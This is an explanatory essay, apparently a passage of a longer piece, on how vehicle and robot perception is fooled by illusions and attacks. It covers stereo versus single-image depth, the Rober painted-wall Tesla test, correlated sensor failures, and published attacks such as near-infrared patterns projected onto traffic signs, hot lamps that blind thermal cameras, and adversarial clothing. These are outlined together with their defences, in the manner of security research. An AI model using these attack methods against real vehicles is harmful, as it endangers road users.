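Reliable distance measurements would show that a cardboard tree is flat, even if it passes every check for unfamiliar scenes, and that a wall painted as open road is closer than the road it depicts. Some people blame the sensor, saying that colour cameras can't supply these measurements and a car therefore needs lidar. Others say ordinary cameras record enough information to calculate the distances, and blame the training because the software doesn't use that information. Which side is right depends largely on whether the software receives one still image or several views of the same scene.

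### One image, many scenes

Take a point that is $X$ metres to the side of a camera, $Y$ metres above it and $Z$ metres in front of it. The camera records it at the pixel position

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fY}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same number leaves $u$ and $v$ unchanged. With $f = 1{,}000$, a 10-metre tree at 50 metres is 200 pixels tall, and so is a 2-metre cutout at 10 metres.

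Each pixel records the light from one direction, but not how far away the surface is. A single image could therefore come from infinitely many scenes, including a flat board with everything printed on it. These scenes produce identical pixels, so no amount of training can teach a system to tell them apart from that image alone.

Software can still estimate distances from one image (monocular depth estimation) because most of the scenes that could have produced the image are very unlikely. Networks learn that parallel lines converge as they recede, that gravel looks finer further away, and that a car 20 pixels wide is probably a distant car rather than a toy. Painters use the same cues to create the appearance of depth on a canvas. If a wall painted to look like a road reproduces these cues perfectly in one image, "open road" is the sensible answer, just as "tree" is for a perfect cutout of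 a tree.

### A second camera, or the same camera a moment later

A second camera removes much of the ambiguity. If two cameras sit side by side a distance $B$ apart, each point appears at a slightly different horizontal position in their images. This shift, called the disparity, is

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}.$$

For two cameras 0.3 metres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a wall 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels, and a stretch of road 60 metres away has a disparity of 5 pixels. Painting a road on the wall doesn't change the wall's disparity, because with these cameras disparity depends only on the distance to the surface.

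The table repeats the calculation for walls further away, each showing a piece of road three times as distant as the wall itself.

| Distance to wall | Disparity of wall | Disparity of the road it depicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 15 px | 5 px | 10 px |
| 32 m | 9.4 px | 3.1 px | 6.3 px |
| 100 m | 3 px | 1 px | 2 px |

Small errors matter much more at long range. If the software misjudges the disparity by one pixel, it places the 20-metre wall between 19 and 21 metres away, but it could place the 100-metre wall anywhere between 75 and 150 metres.

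A car doing 40 mph covers 17.9 metres a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, it stops in 23 metres, and a half-second delay before braking adds another 9. The car therefore has to react by the time the wall is about 32 metres away, where the difference is still about 6 pixels. At 70 mph the stopping distance is about 86 metres, and the difference shrinks to a little over 2 pixels.

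The way disparity changes up the image also helps distinguish a real road from one painted on a wall. If the cameras are 1.5 metres above a flat road, the real road's disparity falls by one pixel for every five rows up the image, reaching zero at the horizon. An upright wall 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels from bottom to top. The two disparities match at the foot of the wall, where the painted road meets the real one, and the difference between them grows further up.

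Stereo software finds disparities by matching small details between the two images. A carefully painted wall has many such details, so it should be easier to measure than a blank white one.

One moving camera can do something similar. As a car drives straight ahead, stationary points spread outwards in the image from the point the car is heading for. If a point starts $r$ pixels from that centre and the car moves $t$ metres towards it, the point ends up at

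$$r' = r\,\frac{Z}{Z-t}.$$

A car at 40 mph travels 9 metres in half a second. If the wall is 50 metres away at the start, a painted mark 100 pixels from the centre of the image moves outwards by about 22 pixels in that time. A real piece of road 150 metres away would move by about 6. The car is then 41 metres from the wall, so it has 9 metres left before it must react. The software can predict the collision without the car's speed, because dividing $r$ by the rate at which it grows gives the time to impact.

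Motion helps least straight ahead, where painters usually put the far end of the road. Only 5 pixels from the centre of the image, a mark on the wall moves by about 1 pixel and the real road by a third of a pixel. The formula also holds only if nothing else is moving. A lorry that keeps the same distance ahead doesn't grow in the image, however close it is. A parked robot can't use motion until it moves.

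Both methods fail on mirrors. If a mirror is 2 metres from a pair of cameras and a chair stands 3 metres in front of the mirror, the chair's reflection shifts between the two cameras exactly as a real chair 5 metres away would. The cameras measure the distance to the reflection correctly but do not detect the glass.

### What depth software does with illusions

Two research groups have tested how well software uses this information. *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MonoTrap, a set of 26 scenes containing flat patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, or like transparent panels with objects behind them. The researchers photographed the scenes with a stereo camera and measured the true distances with a small lidar unit.

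They compared two leading single-image networks, Depth Anything V2 and DepthPro, with RAFT-Stereo, which matches details between two images, and with their own network, which combines both approaches. Before scoring the single-image networks, they stretched and shifted each depth map to fit the true distances as closely as possible. This adjustment is standard because such networks often get relative distances right but not the overall scale. It gives the single-image networks an advantage.

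| Network | Images used | Average error in distance | Pixels within 5% of true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 1 | 28% | 19% |
| DepthPro | 1 | 21% | 23% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 2 | 5.0% | 77% |
| Stereo Anywhere | 2 | 3.5% | 80% |

The single-image figures come from the more forgiving of two fitting methods, which largely ignores areas where the network is badly wrong. With an ordinary fit, the average errors were 53% and 48%. MonoTrap is small, and Bartolomei and colleagues chose its scenes to fool single-image networks, so the table shows that such networks can fail badly on pictures, but not how often they do.

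Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, gathering almost 3,000 scenes with five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, printed or drawn pictures, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors. Most of the material came from the web. They started with 5,226 videos, used a vision-language model to discard unsuitable frames, then removed more by hand. Mirror videos were hard to find, so they produced 234 with video generators such as Sora.

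Labelling these videos again depended on human judgment, because people had to recognise which parts of a scene were pictures. Depth Anything V2 first estimated the distances, but its estimates were completely wrong wherever there was an illusion. People then marked each illusion and part of the surface around it. Software corrected the distances by fitting a plane to that surrounding surface and extending it across the picture.

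The separate test set has 617 real frames from 72 scenes, again with distances measured by lidar, but it covers only paintings, printed pictures and screens. Yao and colleagues tested glass and mirrors on Booster, an existing collection of indoor stereo photographs with many shiny and transparent objects. The table shows the share of pixels where the disparity was wrong by more than 2 pixels.

| Network | Images used | Pictures and screens | Booster, transparent areas | Booster, other areas |
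|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 1 | 61% | 78% | 47% |
| DepthPro, fitted to true distances | 1 | 45% | 64% | 53% |
| VGGT | Several | 53% | 72% | 32% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 2 | 24% | 68% | 13% |
| Yao and colleagues' network | 2 | 27% | 57% | 10% |

RAFT-Stereo's 24% for flat pictures is less serious than it looks, because an error of 2 pixels is small for nearby objects. Its average error in distance was only 4%, and its estimates for over 99% of pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. DepthPro's average error was 9%, far lower than its error on MonoTrap.

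VGGT's score is the most relevant to whether the sensor or the training is at fault. VGGT is a large network that works out the shape of a scene from several views, so it could have measured the distance to the pictures. Yet it made more errors on them than DepthPro did with one image, although DepthPro's score was helped by fitting its estimates to the true distances. Dust3R, a similar network, also got 53% of pixels wrong. Yao and colleagues attribute these errors to a strong bias towards single-image cues. This looks like another shortcut, because perspective and texture nearly always match the geometry in ordinary training scenes, and a network that relies on them there is seldom wrong.

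RAFT-Stereo's design makes that shortcut harder to take, because it explicitly compares the pixels of one image with those of the other. Extra training might explain part of its lead in this test, since Yao and colleagues fine-tuned networks on their illusion videos and don't make clear which rival networks got this training. But extra training can't explain the MonoTrap result, because for that test RAFT-Stereo had trained only on computer-generated scenes, with no special collection of illusions.

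With glass, however, RAFT-Stereo got 68% of the transparent pixels wrong, about as many as the single-image networks did. Stereo matching assumes that a spot on a surface looks the same from both cameras, but on a window the cameras mostly record whatever is behind it or reflected in it. Bartolomei and colleagues also tested RAFT-Stereo on a second collection, LayeredFlow, which has 400 image pairs of transparent objects, and found that it was wrong by more than 5 pixels at 72% of the measured points. They add that glass and mirrors are scarce in stereo training data, partly because lidar can't measure them reliably either.

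### Using the disagreement

Single-image cues and stereo matching often fail on different surfaces, so both groups tried to combine them. It is hard to get a network to choose the right one. Bartolomei and colleagues found that their network didn't learn this from ordinary training scenes alone, so during training they corrupted one source of evidence at random, for example by adding noise to part of it, to make the network rely on the other.

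They also added a rule for mirrors. If the single-image estimate confidently places a surface in front of the point where stereo finds a match, the network discards the stereo matches behind that surface. This rule and the deliberate corruption together reduced the share of wrong pixels on Booster from 11.3% to 9.0%. The share was 17.8% without any single-image evidence.

Yao and colleagues used a vision-language model to decide where to trust stereo. They asked it whether the scene contained anything transparent or reflective, such as a window or showcase, and turned its internal features into a confidence map. In transparent areas, 57% of pixels were wrong with this method, compared with 68% for a simpler way of combining the same evidence. But on pictures and screens, the combined network did slightly worse than RAFT-Stereo. The researchers had not asked the model whether the scene contained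 a picture.

The direction of the disagreement could help identify a fake. A painted road looks further away than it is, so the single-image estimate is too far and the stereo measurement is right. With a mirror, stereo gives the distance to the reflection, which is beyond the glass, and the single-image estimate may be closer to the truth. A system could therefore treat a single-image estimate that is further than the stereo measurement as a sign of a picture, and slow down. Neither group tested such an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. A painting of something that seems to stick out of the wall would look nearer than it is, so the system might mistake it for a mirror.

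### Mark Rober's painted wall

The best-known road test of this question is in *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?* (Rober, 2025), a YouTube video by a former NASA engineer. Rober tested two cars. One was his Tesla Model Y running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. The other was a lidar-equipped prototype based on the Lexus RX, according to *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test* (Glon, 2025). Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, lent him the prototype.

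Rober ran six tests. According to Gizmodo's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Fails the Wile E. Coyote Test*, the Tesla stopped for a child-sized dummy standing in the road, for one that ran out at the last second and for one behind dazzling lights. It hit the dummy in fog and in heavy rain. For the last test, Rober put a styrofoam wall across the whole road, printed with a picture of the road and landscape behind it. The Tesla drove through it at about 40 mph in broad daylight, "without even a slight tap on the brakes", as Rober said in a quotation from George (2025), *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)*.

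Glon, George and Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* all report that the Lexus detected the wall and stopped. Rober's explanation, as Popular Science quotes it, is conditional. He says a car with lidar "would stop" because it detects a wall without using the image. His notes to the video don't mention the result, and the three reports give no stopping distance. The Lexus result is plausible, since the print on a foam wall shouldn't stop a laser from measuring the distance to the wall, but the evidence for it is journalists' accounts of an edited video.

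Viewers soon accused Rober of faking the Tesla's crash. Some thought Autopilot was off, because the car's display seemed to lack the usual signs that it was on. Rober then released longer footage, and Hawkins (2025), in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird*, confirms that it shows Autopilot running a few seconds before the crash.

The footage also showed Autopilot switching off 17 frames before impact. Rober said he didn't know why, and that his feet weren't on the pedals (quoted in Tangermann, *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*). The switch-off makes little difference to the result, because the car was already too close to the wall to stop. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames is just over half a second, or about 10 metres at 40 mph, and the car needed 23 metres to stop even with immediate braking.

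Rober probably filmed more than one run. Hawkins notes that Rober engages Autopilot at 39 mph in the video and at 42 mph in the longer footage. Filming several runs is normal for a YouTube video but a problem for an experiment, because the number of runs and their results are unknown. The wall also had a cartoon-shaped hole cut into it in advance, so Rober had clearly planned for the car to go through.

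Luminar's part in the test is another reason for caution, because the company sells lidar and supplied the car that won. Rober says Luminar paid him nothing, but the company had run its own comparisons with Teslas before, and it promoted the video on its website for a while.

The most common complaint was that Rober should have used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's newer and more capable software. Hawkins replies that it uses the same cameras. That answers the complaint only if the cameras are at fault. A camera moving at 40 mph records enough to distinguish the wall from a road three times as far away, at least outside the centre of the image, so newer software could tell them apart without new hardware. For the same reason, the test doesn't support the claim in The Autopian's *Watch A Tesla And A Lidar-Equipped Car Take The Road-Painted-On-A-Wall* that almost any car without lidar would have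 done as badly. Glon makes a similar guess, but only two cars took part.

A more basic problem is that none of the six tests used a plain wall. Autopilot might have driven through unpainted styrofoam too, in which case the picture didn't cause the crash. This is plausible because Teslas on Autopilot have hit parked emergency vehicles, which weren't disguised as open road. The two cars also had different software and probably different braking rules, so lidar was not the only difference between them.

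Alfaro, in *For Some Reason, People Are Trying to Crash Teslas Into Walls*, mentions a second YouTuber who took a Tesla Cybertruck to another painted wall. A few runs like these can show that a failure is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it happens. Even if a car stopped in all of ten independent runs, its true failure rate could be about 26%, because a car with that rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time.

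A better test would use one car and drive it repeatedly at a plain wall, a painted wall and a wall with the perspective deliberately wrong. Repeating the runs after a software update would show how much the training matters, and adding lidar to the same car would show how much the sensor matters. The test would also include human drivers, as a commenter on The Autopian's article suggested. Rober says a person would notice the small visual inconsistencies, which is likely, but he didn't test it.

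### Projections and screens

A projector can put a figure on a road without needing a wall. Stereo depth would help here too, because a projected pedestrian lies flat on the tarmac. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the image is meant to look like a child 1.2 metres tall standing 20 metres away, the top of the projection would have to land on the road 100 metres from the camera to line up with the child's head. The disparity would fall from 15 pixels at the feet to 3 at the head, whereas a real child's would stay at 15. A figure projected onto an upright surface, such as a parked van, would not show this drop.

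The stop sign that flashed up on a digital billboard is harder to detect by its shape, because real stop signs are also flat. A 2-metre-wide image of a sign on a billboard 50 metres away looks as large as an ordinary 75-centimetre sign at about 19 metres, so a system that measured the true distance would find the sign too large to be real. If the image is life-size, the system has to detect that the sign lies in the same plane as the picture around it and has no post. Either way, it has to measure the distance before the image disappears, and 0.42 seconds is only about 12 frames at 30 frames a second.

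Detecting a photograph of a screen is a similar problem at close range. Yao and colleagues' method for correcting their labels relies on a fact that is useful here. A flat surface satisfies $\alpha X + \beta Y + \gamma Z + \delta = 0$, and dividing by $Z$ turns this into

$$\frac{\alpha}{f}\,u + \frac{\beta}{f}\,v + \gamma + \frac{\delta}{fB}\,d = 0.$$

The disparity of a flat surface therefore changes at a constant rate across the image, even if the surface is tilted. Software can fit this equation to the measured disparities and check how far they depart from it. If a photograph seems to show a room full of furniture but all its measured points fit one plane, the camera was almost certainly pointing at a screen or a print. Real documents and brick walls are also flat, so the software has to compare the measured shape with the depth that the picture appears to show, rather than check for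 flatness alone.

A depth check could have caught many of the photographs of screens that workers sent in for ObjectNet, since it should easily reject a flat screen. It would probably pass a rigid mask, which has roughly the shape of a face. Vetrekar and colleagues' infrared checks would complement it, because they caught masks but struggled with screens.

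## Do different sensors fail on the same scenes?

A camera that mistakes a painted wall for open road does little harm if a lidar beside it measures the distance to the wall. An extra sensor is most useful when it works on the scenes where the others fail. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss the obstacle in 1 out of 100 unusual scenes. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 1 scene out of 10,000. If the lidar instead fails in half the scenes where the camera fails, both miss it in 1 scene out of 200.

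### What a second sensor adds

Let $C$ be a miss by the camera and $L$ a miss by the lidar. The chance that both miss is

$$P(C \cap L) = P(C)\,P(L \mid C).$$

The chance that both sensors miss depends on how often the lidar misses in scenes where the camera fails, and developers seldom have many such scenes to test on. Confirming a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 unusual scenes without a single joint miss. Testing each sensor separately and multiplying the two miss rates is much easier, but it uses the lidar's overall miss rate instead of its rate in scenes where the camera fails.

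Multiplying two sensors' miss rates can greatly underestimate how often both miss, even if their misses are only weakly correlated. If each sensor misses with probability $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss with probability $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that is 0.00109, about 11 times the rate for independent sensors.

Bad weather can produce a larger correlation than that. Suppose 2% of scenes are foggy, each sensor misses 45% of obstacles in fog and 0.1% in clear air, and the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses just under 1 obstacle in 100 overall, but both miss the same obstacle about 1 time in 250, nearly always in fog.

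The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors' reports. A car could brake if either sensor reports an obstacle, or only if both do. The table compares these rules for 10,000 scenes with an obstacle and 10,000 without. Each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 2% of the empty scenes. "Half shared" means that half of each sensor's errors occur in scenes where the other sensor makes the same error.

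| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, half shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Brake if either reports | 1 | 50 | 396 | 300 |
| Brake only if both report | 199 | 150 | 4 | 100 |

If the two sensors fail independently, braking when either one reports an obstacle removes nearly all the misses but almost doubles the false alarms. Braking only when both report one nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the misses. With a third independent sensor that has the same error rates, a majority vote would miss about 3 obstacles and raise about 12 false alarms, both fewer than with one sensor.

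Software can weigh each report by how informative it is instead of counting votes. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 contains an obstacle. With the error rates above, a sensor is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, times as likely to report an obstacle when there is one as when there isn't. Software that treats the sensors as independent multiplies the odds by 49.5 for each report, so after two reports it puts the probability of an obstacle at 71%. If half the errors are shared, the true probability is only 9%, and agreement between sensors can therefore make the software far too confident.

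### Blind spots that nobody arranged

Each sensor's physics gives a rough idea of which failures it shares with the others. The table shows typical outcomes, not measured rates.

| Scene | Colour cameras | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean glass wall | Record mostly what is behind it | Light often passes through | Echo varies with angle | Records the glass surface |
| Mirror | Record the reflection | Measures to the reflection | Echo varies with angle | Records mostly the glass surface |
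| Thick fog | Lose contrast | Loses range | Works fairly well | Usually works better than a colour camera |
| Stopped car ahead | Work | Works | Software may discard the echo | Works if the car is warm or cold enough |
| Cardboard tree | Record a tree | Measures a flat board | Weak echo if the board is dry | Contrast depends on sun and time of day |

Mirrors cause the same error in stereo cameras and lidar. Stereo cameras measure the distance to the reflection instead of the glass, and so does a lidar pulse that bounces off the mirror. Because the two measurements agree, comparing them would seem to confirm the wrong distance. A short-range ultrasonic sensor, like those used for parking cars, could help because sound reflects off the glass itself.

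Fog affects both cameras and lidar. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues note in *The Heat is On* (2026) that fog and rain scatter and absorb lidar's laser light, which reduces its range and accuracy compared with thermal cameras. Radar works better in bad weather, but its resolution is coarse. For example, if a radar can only separate directions 3 degrees apart, two objects 100 metres away must be more than 5 metres apart to show up as two.

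This coarseness is part of the reason radar has trouble with stopped cars. Radar measures an object's distance and how fast it is approaching, so a moving car stands out from the road around it. A stopped car approaches at the same speed as every bridge, road sign and metal drain cover ahead. If the radar can't separate echoes in the lane from those off a sign above it, braking for every still object would cause constant false alarms, so developers have often made the software ignore many of these echoes. The radar still receives the stopped car's echo, but when the software ignores it, the approaching car has to rely on its other sensors to avoid a crash.

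A thermal camera loses an object when the object and its background emit equal amounts of radiation. This often happens around sunrise and sunset, when things that warm and cool at different speeds pass through the same temperature. The temperatures don't have to match exactly, because surfaces also differ in how well they emit. The radiation from a surface at absolute temperature $T$ is roughly

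$$M = \varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4,$$

where $\sigma$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$, the emissivity, is between 0 and 1. A surface at 27°C with an emissivity of 0.95 emits as much as one at 31°C with an emissivity of 0.90. This resembles metamerism in colour cameras, where different spectra produce the same pixel.

### Infrared light on traffic signs

Anyone who sets out to fool a system chooses the scene, which makes average failure rates a poor guide. Over the scenes $s$ that occur naturally, the joint miss rate is

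$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(C \cap L \mid s),$$

but an attacker looks for the scene with the highest $P(C \cap L \mid s)$, however rare it would be by chance. Sensors that record light beyond human vision also give the attacker a way to act unnoticed. A passer-by may notice a sticker on a stop sign, but not a pattern of infrared light.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), shone near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs. The signs looked normal to people, but a colour camera without an infrared filter recorded the patterns as a colour change, mainly in the red channel.

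They first simulated the effect by editing photographs. In near-darkness, the software read edited stop signs as speed limits in 76% of cases on a German collection of signs and 98% on an American one. At a simulated brightness of 5,000 lux, which is many times dimmer than direct sunlight, these rates fell to 1% and 26%.

In physical trials at about 1,000 lux, all the patterns worked indoors with the main camera in its starting position, but as few as 50% worked from other positions. Outdoors, 70% to 100% worked, depending on the signs and the intended mistake, but each figure comes from only ten patterns. With the camera in a car moving at 30 km/h, the software misread or missed the sign in 84% to 98% of video frames. The equipment cost less than $50.

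Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used a near-infrared display that an attacker can switch on remotely. They tested 12 models on a real stop sign, and seven of these on a 30 km/h sign as well. Most models read the stop sign correctly from 5 metres but wrongly from 15 or 20. A car doing 30 km/h needs 9 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and the same braking rate as for the painted wall, so a correct reading at 5 metres comes too late.

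Kühr and colleagues also drove towards the speed limit sign in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h. The software misread the sign in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the run. The display doesn't work in bright daylight, because the camera's exposures are then too short to capture the whole pattern.

Both teams used separate camera modules and publicly available models, so their results don't show that a car on sale would drive through a stop sign. A complete car might also use a map, other sensors or an earlier reading of the same sign. Zimmer and colleagues reply that maps can be missing or out of date, and that a car would probably brake if its map and the sign disagreed. They also cite earlier work showing that modern cars, including the Tesla Model 3, often have no infrared filter.

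Adding a filter is the simplest defence. When Kühr and colleagues photographed their display with and without one, using the same type of sensor, the two models they tested got every unfiltered image wrong and every filtered image right. But a filter also removes infrared light that helps a camera at night.

A camera with a separate infrared channel could avoid that trade-off. Without a filter, the red value is a sum of visible and near-infrared light:

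$$R = \int_{\text{visible}} L(\lambda)\,S_R(\lambda)\,d\lambda + \int_{\text{near-infrared}} L(\lambda)\,S_R(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

The software receives only the total, so it can't remove the attacker's contribution. If filtered cells recorded the colours and other cells recorded the infrared, the colour image would show an ordinary stop sign and the infrared image would show the pattern. The software could then read the sign from the colour image and treat the mismatch as a warning. Such a sensor would also help distinguish leaves from green paint, so the attacks are a stronger argument against mixing infrared into colour than against recording infrared at all.

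Software can also look for traces of the attack in an ordinary image. Kühr and colleagues' detector found between 55% and 99% of the displays, depending on the test, with two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images. But it relies on how one sensor turns infrared into magenta. Zimmer and colleagues counted the separate shapes on a sign, because their patterns add many edges. With a still camera, this check reduced the attack's success to about 2%. From a moving car, where signs are often small and blurred, 25% of the attacks still worked.

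### Heat lamps and thermal cameras

A thermal camera doesn't depend on sunlight or headlights, but one very hot object can reduce the contrast in the rest of its picture. The sensor distinguishes thousands of levels of heat, while detection software usually takes images with 256 shades of grey. Suppose a scene ranges from 10°C to 40°C and the camera divides that range evenly into 256 shades. A pedestrian 5 degrees warmer than the background is then about 43 shades away from it. If something at 210°C enters the picture and the camera extends its range to include it, that difference shrinks to about 6 shades.

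Thermal cameras for cars usually use more complex conversions to preserve contrast. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that these can behave much like the even division when a scene contains very different temperatures, and that a hot lamp can exploit this. Thermal cameras also recalibrate every few minutes, and a hot shape in view at the wrong moment can leave a false image that appears later and remains after the lamp is gone.

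The researchers put three thermal cameras on a car moving at 40 km/h and ran three detectors on the recordings. The table gives the range across detectors for missed pedestrians and the lowest reported rate for false detections.

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | At least 92% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | At least 84% |

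These results come from physical tests, but they measure what the detectors reported, not whether a car would have braked. For the stationary test at night, the researchers also adjusted one camera's settings to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. The tests don't show how often ordinary streets produce those conditions.

The most relevant result for sensor fusion comes from edited images. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two models that combine colour and thermal pictures. They edited only the thermal pictures, so the colour ones still showed each pedestrian. Both models had scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for pedestrian detection, and the edits lowered one score by 0.80 and the other by 0.31. A different edit made the models report pedestrians who weren't there, with success rates of up to 91% and 98%.

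The colour images contained evidence against both errors, so the problem was how the models combined the colour and thermal images. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that one model gives priority to thermal features because its designers expected colour images to be poor in bad light.

A separate colour detector would help, but the best way to combine it with the thermal detector depends on the attack. If the car brakes when either one detects a pedestrian, it protects someone the lamp has hidden from the thermal camera, but it also brakes for false pedestrians. Braking only when both detect a pedestrian avoids those false alarms but leaves the hidden person unprotected. At night, when the thermal camera is most useful, the colour camera may record too little to show whether anyone is there.

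The researchers also repaired the processing inside the thermal camera. One method leaves out very hot regions when setting the contrast, which cut the drop in detection performance from 50% to 4%. Their methods for removing false shapes worked every time in their outdoor tests. The researchers designed the attacks in those tests themselves, so the tests don't show how well the repairs would work against an attacker who knew about them.

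### Fooling two kinds of camera together

Earlier attacks on infrared detectors usually did not target other sensors. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, 2024) reports that, in a physical test, stickers hid two real cars from an infrared detector 91% of the time. Randomly shaped stickers worked only 6% of the time, so covering part of the car wasn't enough. A colour camera or lidar could still have detected the cars.

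In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to fool colour and thermal detection at the same time. The clothing was meant to work from every side, whereas several earlier patches worked only within about 30 degrees of straight ahead. They tested it on detectors that combine colour and thermal images at different stages, and on pairs of separate detectors. The attack's average success rate was 99.6% in simulation and 71.0% in physical trials.

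The physical result matters because it includes systems many people would expect to be robust, but the attack was noticeably weaker outside the simulation. The attack also counted as a success whenever the detector's confidence score for the person was below 0.6, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the misses, though with more false alarms.

A 71% success rate may not be enough for someone who has to stay hidden. If detection attempts were independent, the chance of evading ten in a row would be $0.71^{10}$, or about 3%. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the true chance could be much higher. Images from different angles and distances would give the system more new information than extra frames from the same place.

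Simulation can also include things that an attacker can't easily do. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) edited images from four public collections so that a target appeared in slightly different places in the visible and infrared pictures. Detectors that expect the two pictures to line up then had trouble matching them. Against the model they studied most closely, their full method succeeded in 57% to 66% of cases, depending on the collection.

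Their tests of the separate parts are more informative about physical attacks. On one collection, a basic visible patch succeeded in 32% of cases, and adding an infrared effect raised this to 53%. Making the patch blend in with its surroundings lowered it to 44%. Success rose to 60% only when the researchers used software to cut the target out of the infrared picture and paste it elsewhere. A physical attack couldn't do this, because a real object can't be in two places. The infrared effects also came from a learned model of how colours appear in infrared rather than from measurements of a physical patch.

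A mismatch could happen without an attacker, though. If the two cameras take their pictures 50 milliseconds apart, a car crossing in front of them at 10 metres per second moves half a metre between the two pictures. Zhu, Ming and colleagues say that their shift represents such timing differences. Developers therefore have a reason to test fusion models on badly synchronised recordings, whether or not anyone can cause the problem on purpose.

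*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends these attacks beyond detectors to vision-language models that take visible and infrared images.

The comparison with a basic visible patch supports one of the main arguments for extra sensors, that fooling several is harder than fooling one. Materials must work in both bands, and a change that helps in one can hurt in the other. An attack on a colour camera, a thermal camera and a lidar would also have to produce the right shape. But the added difficulty may be small. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues used cheap, common materials, and attackers who fail on the road can often try again.

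### Camouflage and decoys

Armies have dealt with this problem since infrared film began to reveal painted equipment. Modern multispectral camouflage is designed to reduce the contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings in several bands at once, typically visible light, near-infrared, thermal infrared and radar. A net that matches the colour of leaves but lets a hot engine show through is little use against a thermal camera. Blocking the heat works only temporarily, because the heat has to go somewhere. A net that matches a forest at noon may also stand out from it after dark.

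A decoy has to attract attention. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used inflatable or wooden copies of military equipment, some with heat sources or radar reflectors. Russia has also sent cheap decoy drones along with its attack drones, and some carry a lens that strengthens their radar echo. These additions suggest that decoy makers expect the enemy to compare sensors. A wooden launcher without a heater may fool a colour camera, but an operator with a thermal camera can notice that there is no engine heat.

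Radar is surprisingly easy to imitate. Small boats carry metal corner reflectors so that ships can detect them, because three metal plates at right angles send radar back the way it came. For triangular plates that meet along edges of length $a$, the strongest echo at wavelength $\lambda$ is equivalent to a target with a radar cross-section of

$$\sigma_{\text{radar}} = \frac{4\pi a^4}{3\lambda^2}.$$

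A corner reflector with 30-centimetre edges would fit in a rucksack, but at a wavelength of 3 centimetres its radar cross-section is about 38 square metres. An echo of the right strength is therefore weak evidence that a target is real. A detailed radar image is harder to fake because the echoes have to come from the right places.

Claims about how many missiles decoys have drawn often come from armies and manufacturers with an interest in the answer, so decoys are better evidence of how deceivers adapt than of how often they succeed. A decoy doesn't have to fool every sensor every time to be worth using. If a $500 heater makes a decoy 1 percentage point more likely to draw a $1 million missile, the enemy's expected loss rises by $10,000.

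Requiring several sensors to agree makes a decoy harder to build, because it has to fool every sensor, but it makes camouflage easier, because hiding from one sensor is enough to prevent a detection. An army may accept missing some real targets to avoid wasting missiles on decoys, but missing a pedestrian is usually unacceptable for a car. Watching for longer helps against both decoys and camouflage, since a real launcher eventually drives away and leaves tracks, and a hidden vehicle has to move to be useful.

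## Do larger models cope better with odd scenes?

A soldier who suspects a decoy can use sensors, but he also knows that a real launcher needs a crew. Vision-language models could in principle apply such general knowledge to a picture. If so, a larger model trained on more data might be enough to handle unusual scenes. Larger networks already do much better on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but those photographs mostly show ordinary objects in odd settings, and models have done worse when the object itself is odd.

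### Expectations learned from text

A typical vision-language model starts with a vision encoder, a network that splits the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model processes the patches together with the question and produces an answer. It learned from a huge amount of text, so its answers depend on what is usually true as well as on the picture.

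These expectations can help. If a strip of bare cardboard is visible along the edge of a tree, a model that has learned about theatres can connect it with stage props. Yao and colleagues relied on similar knowledge when they used a vision-language model to judge where stereo would fail. But such a model has also learned that dogs have four legs, which is misleading when a picture shows a dog with five.

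Bayes' rule describes how an expectation and a picture $I$ ought to combine:

$$\frac{P(\text{five} \mid I)}{P(\text{four} \mid I)} = \frac{P(I \mid \text{five})}{P(I \mid \text{four})} \times \frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})}.$$

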